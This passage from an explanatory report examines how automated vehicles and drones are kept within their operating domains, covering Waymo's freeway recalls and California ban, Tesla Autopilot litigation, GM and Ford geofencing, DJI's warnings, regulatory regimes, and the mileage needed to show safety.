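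Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise freeway roadworks better, rank them above other hazards where appropriate, and slow the car whenever it detected that the car might be in a work zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks beforehand and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a work zone.

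The update reached the first vehicles on 16 June and all of them by 29 June. Waymo reported that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Press accounts put the return in July. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost and a weaker source than the filing, gives 29 July for Phoenix. Both Waymo and the press could be right if the first trips carried no paying passengers.

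### New entries and the California ban

By the autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo reported 11 entries since 1 October in a further filing, NHTSA recall 26E086. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates eight of them between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the approved scope of operation to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. The other three entries happened on 9 November, in lanes closed by cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a machine translation of a Reuters report.

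The count shows that the June software had not solved the problem, but it starts on 1 October, so it doesn't show how the software performed over the summer. The 6 November limit had not solved the problem either, although three days is too short to tell whether it made entries less frequent.

Reducing exposure is a weaker aim than exclusion. The cars could presumably still use freeways that Waymo believed were open, and when Waymo was wrong, they had to recognise the cones themselves, which they had already failed to do. This kind of limit depends on somebody knowing where every closure is, whereas excluding all freeways requires only a map of them.

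Two events in early November led to the ban. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The zone was an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them, a procedure called a traffic break. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

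On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called these operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. According to CBS News, the department noted that the November events came despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective measures that followed the May events. The ban has no end date, and before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

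Waymo stopped its freeway rides the same day in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, where California's order did not apply. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company emphasised that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it reported none for the 11 entries in the new recall. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company called the recall a standard step in validating its technology as it moves into more complex driving.

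The absence of injuries is evidence in Waymo's favour, since the cars may well have avoided workers and equipment even in places they should not have entered, but it is weak evidence. If one entry in ten led to a collision, the chance of seeing none would still be about 31 per cent in 11 independent entries and about 8 per cent in all 24 entries since April.

The entries weren't independent either. Five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If the three cars near Burlingame are among the eight earlier entries in the new recall, 18 of the 24 happened on four days. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a layout of cones that confuses one is likely to confuse the next, whereas when a human driver misreads a closure, the driver behind may not make the same mistake. The 24 entries therefore amount to fewer than 24 separate tests of the cars' ability to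 avoid a collision.

Whether the cars met something new depends on how finely one divides the types of construction zone. TNW points out that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, and a Waymo engineer had mentioned them before the service opened. But each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs, lights and vehicles, so a car trained on many sites can still misread another. In either case, the cars failed to recognise or respect a closure inside the domain that Waymo had declared, which includes freeways.

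### Police signals and school buses

Police also stop traffic by hand, not only with traffic breaks like the one on Interstate 280. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic at a junction told it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car moved forward because the junction looked clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle. AutoSpies is not a strong source for such detail, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions and that its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked.

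The car handled the unusual part correctly, but it wrongly stopped following the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. A domain monitor that checked the map, the weather and the type of road would have found nothing wrong.

During the traffic break on Interstate 280 on 6 November, the police held back traffic so that debris could be cleared from the road, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo finished updating its cars' response to hand signals at junctions that day, but the update would not obviously have helped on the interstate, where the police were using their vehicles to hold back traffic. The June software had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

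An officer's raised hand, a line of cones and a patrol car across two lanes all mean much the same thing to a human driver, but Waymo's remedies dealt with them separately. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who thinks the data show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers but says they often can't understand context. These views are compatible because most miles of driving require little understanding of context.

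Waymo had an earlier problem with school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus but then passed it while the lights were still flashing. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

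The cars were designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature began to cause trouble after a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with this behaviour.

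The update had changed the driving software while the buses and the domain stayed the same, so evidence from the earlier software no longer fully applied. The crash record is also harder to interpret because it combines miles driven by many versions of the software. The newest version can have a serious fault long before that fault affects the average.

The school-bus fault resembles the cones of 18 May and the water in San Antonio. In each case, at least some of the cars may have detected what should have made them stop but given more weight to something else. Much of the engineering described so far tries to make sure that a vehicle detects the edge of its domain, but these failures show that a car can still do the wrong thing when detection works.

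Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It said its updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times.

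Waymo's comparison could still be correct, since human drivers also pass stopped school buses. But the company could have kept its cars off streets near schools when the buses run, a restriction that does not depend on the software making the right decision. This would have prevented many of these encounters, but it would also have reduced service somewhat every school day.

### When the boundary itself causes trouble

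None of these recalls was for a car that crossed the outer edge of its mapped area. Limits that a company can draw on a map seem to be the easiest to keep, but they can still cause problems, as they did in San Francisco in April 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission had approved Waymo's use of freeways in early March, but the company was still using Bay Area freeways only with a human driver.

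One evening, a Waymo car returning to its depot reached a closed road near an on-ramp to Highway 101. The only other route was the freeway, which Waymo did not yet let its cars use without a driver, so the car pulled over in a coned-off area. Other vehicles, some driven by humans and some by software, followed it into the closure, and six Waymo cars got stuck. Clearing the lanes took 30 minutes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

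The closure was temporary, and keeping driverless cars off freeways was Waymo's own practice. Either alone would probably have been manageable, but together they left the car with no route that Waymo allowed. A company that excludes a type of road therefore has to check that its cars can still leave every place they are allowed to enter, even when another road is closed.

The ban of November 2026 removed those routes again. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the ban could change the length and cost of rides. Koopman, who welcomed California's firmness, told The New York Times that airports make up much of Waymo's potential business and are hard to serve without highways. WFTV quotes him as saying that passengers can reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, "but it's not a lot of fun".

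Sending the same trips through the city means the cars no longer meet freeway roadworks at high speed, but they pass more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's published record is strongest on city streets, so this is probably a reasonable trade-off for its passengers, at least until the cars can reliably recognise a closed lane.

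## Who keeps a system inside its domain

A state can limit where automated vehicles drive, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. The vehicle's software can also enforce a limit by not running outside the domain. Or the maker can state the limit in a manual and rely on the user to observe it.

| Enforcer | Method | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Software refuses to run outside the limit (a *lockout*) | The system can detect the limit |
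| The user | A manual or an on-screen warning | The user knows the limit, notices it and obeys |
| The state | A permit, with penalties | Officials learn of a breach and have a suitable penalty |

Carmakers have tried both of the first two methods with driver assistance (Level 2), which a human must supervise.

### Autopilot and its manual

Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The manual for the 2019 Model S warned that Autosteer was only for use on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. But the car let drivers activate it on two-lane county roads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

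By then the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, had already asked makers of Level 2 systems to take a different approach by limiting the systems' use to the conditions they were designed for and getting better at sensing whether the driver was paying attention. It made these recommendations to six carmakers in its 2017 report on a May 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla did not respond. It contends that NHTSA, which oversees recalls, later rejected the recommendations.

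In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a road in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died too. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable conditions had contributed to the crash. The road had a central reservation but also junctions and driveways, so a driver who had read the manual could reasonably have thought it counted as a highway. A lockout would at least have forced Tesla to decide which roads qualified.

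In the Florida case, Tesla accepted the plaintiffs' definition of an operational design domain but called it incomplete, arguing that at Level 2 the driver determines when it is appropriate to switch the system on. SAE International does divide the work this way, but that doesn't settle whether a maker that knows drivers are ignoring a limit should do more than repeat the limit.

Drivers may also stop believing a warning because the system usually works where the manual says not to use it. Suppose Autopilot would crash once every 200,000 miles on county roads if the driver never intervened. Someone who used it there for ten miles a day would average about 55 years between crashes. Almost every driver's experience would suggest that the limit was too cautious, even if it were well justified across a million cars.

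### The 2023 recall

NHTSA investigated Autopilot for years and concluded that its controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and the way it took over driving tasks made drivers more likely to trust it. NHTSA also thought the name was misleading. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars (recall 23V-838) to update their software. The update still let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for, but it made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

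The recall therefore gave the car more control over who could use Autopilot, but drivers still chose which roads to use it on. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes since the recall, of which 14 were front-end crashes or involved the driver switching the system off by accident. Without the number of miles driven, this count can't show whether crashes had become less frequent.

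### The Benavides verdict

The most detailed public record of a driver ignoring Autopilot's limits comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road, an undivided, two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot capped the car's speed at 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour) on such roads. McGee overrode the cap by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour), while Autopilot kept steering.

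He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

To apply the 45 mph limit, the car had to classify the road as something other than a highway. Tesla's software could therefore already distinguish, at least roughly, the roads the manual recommended from those it advised against. Tesla used that information to restrict speed but not to keep Autopilot off.

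In three months, McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. About 66 seconds before the impact, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake.

The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not alert McGee or brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46 metres away. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, even an alert driver would have needed about 78 metres to stop on a dry road. An attentive driver would not have needed the alert, though. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds, away.

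In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. An expert on autonomous systems had told the jurors that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was explicitly not designed for (Bolado, 2025, *Expert Calls Tesla Autopilot Defective For Lack Of Geofencing*).

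It is less clear that a lockout would have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The best argument that a lockout would have helped is that a driver who has to steer has an immediate reason to look up when the car starts to drift. Mary Cummings, one of the experts, blamed complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do, but she had no study showing that Tesla's wording confused its users. She thought the later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot by then.

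The plaintiffs also said the car should have had a camera to watch the driver and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. So the verdict doesn't establish that the missing geofence alone made the car defective.

After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the injuries. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. Meanwhile, the company settled a series of other cases and retired the Autopilot name, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026).

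Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that geofencing was not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected it. They also warn that manufacturers will stop offering new safety features if including one exposes them to claims that they should have included more. That concern is reasonable for features nobody knew how to build, but less so for geofencing, which a competitor was already selling.

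### Super Cruise and BlueCruise

General Motors introduced that competitor, Super Cruise, on the Cadillac CT6 in 2017. It let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on divided highways the company had mapped, and a camera checked that they were watching the road. GM has since added many more roads, including some undivided ones. Ford's BlueCruise, which followed in 2021, also limits hands-free driving to highways the company has approved, which it calls Blue Zones.

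With either system, the geofence prevents hands-free driving on unapproved roads, even if the driver ignores the manual, forgets it or misjudges whether the road is approved.

Keeping an automated driving system from switching on is also much safer than shutting it off while the car is moving. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds after its system shut down. NHTSA found that a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A geofence could cause the same kind of crash if it shut the system off abruptly at the boundary. A car that reaches the end of its mapped road therefore has to give the driver time to take over.

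A lockout does not prevent failures inside the domain. In February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car on Interstate 10 in San Antonio and killed the driver of that car. The following week another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed two people. Both crashes happened at night on the type of road BlueCruise was made for, and both Fords were travelling at more than 70 miles per hour.

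NHTSA opened an inquiry that April and upgraded it in January 2025. Ford had told the agency that it designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 miles per hour or more, to avoid braking for false detections at long range. Ford therefore accepted that the system would miss some obstacles on roads where missing one is especially dangerous. Its geofence could not help, because the cars were on roads where the system was allowed to operate.

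A lockout reduces crashes only if drivers are safer outside the domain without the system than with it. In an invented example, drivers use an assistance system for 100 million miles a year, 10 million of them outside its domain. They have one crash per million miles inside the domain and three per million outside it, for a total of 120. With a lockout, they have to drive the 10 million miles themselves, and they have two crashes per million. The total falls to 110, and the 90 crashes inside the domain still happen. If drivers had four crashes per million miles without assistance, the lockout would raise the total to 130.

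### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

A geofence excludes little when a system is meant to work on nearly every road. Tesla's current Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a much broader domain than Autopilot had and also steers on city streets. Many of FSD's important limits are conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, which can occur on any road.

FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was no longer good enough, so that the car could alert the driver. This software performs part of the function of a domain monitor. NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether it works.

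By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

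Tesla started work on a software update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla says that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the glare problem, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

The count of nine crashes, small for a system in millions of cars, is a poor guide to how common the problem is. NHTSA has not published a crash rate for poor visibility, and it suspects under-reporting because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for crashes with FSD switched on. The crash descriptions are more useful, since they show that the software can miss conditions it is supposed to detect.

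In March, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which conditions of reduced visibility make FSD hand over to the driver, which ones it recognises but drives through, and which it cannot recognise. It also asked for the internal papers behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA had not yet decided whether FSD was defective.

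The letter also asks for the time between steps, from when something that obscures the view first appears to when the system switches off. Suppose a car at 105 kilometres per hour takes two seconds to recognise a bank of dust and one more to alert the driver, who needs another three to take over. The car will travel 175 metres in those six seconds. If the driver can see only 100 metres into the dust, the handover may come too late.

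Drivers cannot reliably enforce this kind of limit on their own. A human can see the glare but can't directly tell how much of the road the cameras no longer capture, especially if the car keeps driving smoothly. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene. McGee could have followed the manual just by knowing what kind of road he was on, but a driver using FSD in dust needs the system to report that its cameras are impaired.

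### DJI's change from lockouts to warnings

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, has shifted enforcement from the drone towards the pilot. Its geofencing system used to stop drones from flying near sensitive sites such as major airports unless the pilot had the area unlocked. In January 2025 the company replaced its own restricted zones in the United States with zones based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who tries to fly into one now gets a warning and can dismiss it.

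DJI gave several reasons for removing the lockouts. It thought the pilot should make the final decision, because the pilot is legally responsible for the flight. The lockouts had also delayed people with permission to fly, including emergency crews who needed a drone quickly. The FAA does not require manufacturers to build in geofencing, and American rules now require most drones to broadcast their identity and location, which helps the authorities find offenders. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier.

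Delays like this are a drawback of lockouts, because a map doesn't show who has permission to be in a place. A fire service, for example, may have good reason to fly its drone beside an airport. DJI could unlock a zone for an authorised user, but only if that user had time to ask.

Still, the warning protects against fewer mistakes, because it helps a careful pilot who didn't know about the restriction but not one who habitually dismisses messages. Broadcasting a drone's identity may deter deliberate offenders and help the police afterwards, but it doesn't stop a drone already flying towards an aircraft.

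The case for DJI's change is stronger than the case for letting Autosteer run on county roads. The airport zones protect other people's airspace rather than mark where the drone stops working well. An authorised flight there can therefore be safe, but an authorisation would not have helped Autopilot handle a T-junction.

### Permits in California

To get a permit to deploy driverless cars to the public in California, manufacturers must declare a domain to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a requirement since 2018. They must also certify that the cars cannot operate autonomously in areas outside that domain. The manufacturer's software enforces this limit, and the state can act against the manufacturer if the software fails.

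For years the DMV could punish rule-breaking only by suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions. The DMV did not want to take the whole fleet off the road, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 per cent cut in its size. In October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash to officials.

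Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can impose penalties more severe than a negotiated cut but less severe than a suspension. It can limit the size of a fleet, its speed, its hours and the weather it drives in, or exclude an area or a type of road. November's freeway ban, for example, left Waymo's cars running on city streets. The DMV can also require a human test driver on board. A company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

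A regulator is more likely to use a moderate penalty than one that closes a whole business, and a narrow restriction can be tailored to the failure. But the DMV first has to find out about the failure. It used to learn of stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news. Companies must now report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

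The police can also cite a company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Koopman says that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the consequences of the citation are what matter. Under the new powers, the DMV could narrow a company's domain in response to a series of citations.

The new rules also let local emergency officials set a temporary boundary during a fire or a shooting by sending manufacturers an electronic message that marks an area to avoid. Each company then has two minutes to direct its cars to comply. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The companies had to be ready by 1 July, according to Zhou's *New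 California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026).

Because officials supply this boundary, the cars don't have to recognise the emergency themselves. That would help a great deal at a large fire, but somebody has to send the message, and the officials best placed to send it may be busy with the emergency. Even if a company issues its instruction within two minutes, cars that are stuck in traffic or have lost their data connection can still be inside the boundary much later.

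California has written part of the domain itself for heavy lorries, which it previously excluded. Driverless lorries may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and distribution centres, or in limited cases such as detours. The DMV had proposed making companies submit every route, but dropped the idea after they objected that the list would be a burden to maintain. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department will rely instead on the company's description of its safety case, regular data reports and requests for information about incidents. This is more practical for a large fleet, but it shifts some of the state's checking from before the lorries drive to afterwards.

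### United Nations, European and British rules

American carmakers don't need government approval before they sell a driver-assistance system. They certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it later finds a defect. That is why investigators and courts took up the dispute about where Autopilot should work after the cars were on the road.

Countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations require approval before sale. The manufacturer declares the system's limits, a national authority checks the design with the help of a testing body, and other participating countries recognise the approval. This process applies to automated lane keeping under Regulation 157 and to driver assistance under Regulation 171, which has been in force since September 2024. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to state the boundaries within which a system is designed to assist, and requires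 the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged.

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis and driverless shuttles, since 2022. The manufacturer describes the domain and has to show that the vehicle can recognise the domain's edge and respond safely. The approval authority audits the evidence and arranges tests. Member states can still regulate where an approved vehicle operates and how local services run, so approval alone does not let it drive everywhere in the EU.

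Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a more direct role in setting the limits. A company applies to have a vehicle authorised as self-driving, and the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances each self-driving feature may be used. The company takes on continuing responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government has been aiming to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

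| | Who declares the domain | Who checks it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | The manufacturer | A national approval authority and a testing body | Withdrawal of approval |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | The manufacturer, while member states control local operation | A national approval authority and a testing body | Corrective measures, recall, withdrawal of approval, or fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
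| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The company applies, and the authorisation specifies the limits | The transport secretary | Compliance notices, fines, or a changed, suspended or withdrawn authorisation |

In all three systems, the authority depends heavily on the company's own evidence. It can test a vehicle on some roads and audit how the engineers worked, but it cannot test every combination of conditions in the domain. If approval had been required before sale, an official could have asked why Autosteer switched on where its manual said it shouldn't, but would have been less likely to discover that a particular kind of dust stops a camera from working.

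The British Act also generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised feature is in control. This protection does not cover driver assistance, so a British driver who bent down to find a phone while using a Level 2 system would still be answerable for running the stop sign.

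## How domains are enlarged

To enlarge a domain, a company gathers evidence that its system can handle a new place, type of road or kind of weather, then starts using the system under the new conditions on a small scale. The hardest part is deciding how much of the evidence from the old domain still applies.

Robotaxi companies have a strong commercial reason to expand, because their cars can take only trips that start and end inside the service area. If the area contains half of a city's addresses and people travel between addresses at random, only a quarter of trips qualify. Real trips are often short, so more of them would qualify, but business still tends to grow faster than the area. In Denver, Waymo served 60 square miles (155 square kilometres), which did not include the airport. A reporter for KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) lived outside the area and walked for 20 minutes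 to be picked up.

### Adding a city

Waymo adds a city in roughly six stages, some of which overlap.

1. *Manual driving.* People drive the cars around the city while the sensors record its streets and traffic. In Philadelphia this began in the summer of 2025, according to Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*.
2. *Supervised driving.* The software drives, with a specialist at the wheel. Philadelphia reached this stage in December 2025.
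3. *Simulation and closed courses.* Engineers stage situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road.
4. *A safety argument.* The company decides whether the evidence is good enough to remove the specialist, and applies for any permits it needs.
5. *Driverless testing.* Waymo's cars entered this phase in downtown Detroit in October 2026, as Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, reported.
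6. *Limited release.* Invited riders use the service first, and later anyone can.

Waymo took about a year to go from announcing its plans for Denver, in September 2025, to carrying its first public riders there, in September 2026. Ten months after the announcement, *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported that driverless operation was weeks away.

The last stage has sometimes been much quicker. Dallas had its first invited riders in February 2026 and opened to everyone on 4 August, after nearly 150,000 people had used the service, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). San Diego and Tampa went from invited riders to open service in about six weeks, according to another *From the road* post dated 14 October (2026). Waymo may have needed less new evidence by then, or it may just have had more cars available.

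A small release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. By late September, for example, a Waymo car had driven past barricades into a Denver farmers' market. Nobody was hurt, and because Waymo had few cars in a small area, it had a chance to correct the fault before many other cars repeated it.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve a larger area, and Waymo then has to update its passenger safety plan for the California Public Utilities Commission. The Commission's approval came about seven weeks after the Department's in 2024 and nine weeks after it in 2025. Almost nine months passed between the two most recent approvals, including two months before Waymo filed the new plan. Commission staff later asked for more information about unaccompanied children and about protecting riders during major disruptions.

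### Waymo's growth

| Date | What Waymo added |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Driverless service for the public in Phoenix |
| August 2023 | Approval for paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| March 2024 | Approval for parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| March 2025 | Austin, through Uber |
| November 2025 | Freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix |
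| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa |

Waymo was in five cities in November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*) and in 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet grew more slowly, from about 2,500 cars to just over 4,000, so the average number of cars per city fell.

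Waymo's expansion to freeways added a new type of road in cities where its cars already drove. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo kept the software and sensors it used on city streets and added closed-course and simulation tests. It offered freeway routes first to riders who had opted in to new features. Waymo designed the cars to leave the freeway and stop on a nearby road if they needed to pull over. In Dallas, it described driverless freeway testing as the final step before public rides. These preparations did not prevent the failures at roadworks that led Waymo to withdraw from freeways in November 2026.

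Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps for extending the domain to winter weather. Waymo first drives in places such as the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula to learn what winter roads are like, from a light dusting to a whiteout. Engineers then build general abilities into the system, so that it can tell snow, slush and ice from bare road and slow down when it detects less grip. They test these abilities on real roads, on closed courses where the car loses traction on ice, and in simulations that include a snowstorm in New Orleans. Finally, Waymo sets guidelines for when the cars may operate in local conditions.

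Because of the final step, a city can be on the company's map months before its most difficult weather is in the domain.

### How many miles prove a car safe

If a car has driven *n* miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably low, but we can't conclude that it is zero. Let *r* be the true rate per mile. If failures are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

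*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3 million miles without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure over that distance would have been more than 95 per cent.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate is lower, a company needs about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

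A death during the test doesn't prove that the car is worse than human drivers, but it does raise the number of miles needed.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A safe car can easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing. Even a car with a tenth of the human death rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

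Waymo had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by February 2026, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). That was a large total for the industry but less than the 275 million, and it combined miles from several cities and many software versions. On a strict reading of the calculation, the count would restart at zero with each new release.

Companies partly avoid this problem by looking at less severe crashes, which are more common. Waymo had about 100 cars in Atlanta in November 2025. If each drove 150 miles a day, they would take 50 years to complete the 275 million miles needed to assess deaths. But if human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles, the fleet could show that its rate is lower by driving 600,000 miles without one, which would take 40 days. A company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its cars cause many injuries in a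 new city, but it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere for deaths.

### How much evidence carries over

Every real expansion relies on some, but not all, of the evidence from the existing domain carrying over to the new one. If none did, each new city would need its own 275 million miles of driving, and no company could open a second one. Treating all of it as valid would let a company move from Phoenix to Denver without any testing, which would mean assuming that snow makes no difference.

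One way to work out how much is to separate the familiar driving from the new. If a share *s* of the miles is in new conditions, the overall crash rate is:

*r* = (1 − *s*) × *r*(familiar) + *s* × *r*(new)

For example, a company's cars might have at most one injury crash per million miles on clear roads. The company wants to enter a city where 5 per cent of driving is on snow, and its cars have driven 50,000 miles on snow without an injury crash. By the 3/*n* rule, their rate on snow could still be as high as 60 per million miles. The overall bound is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60, or just under four per million, which is below the human rate of five.

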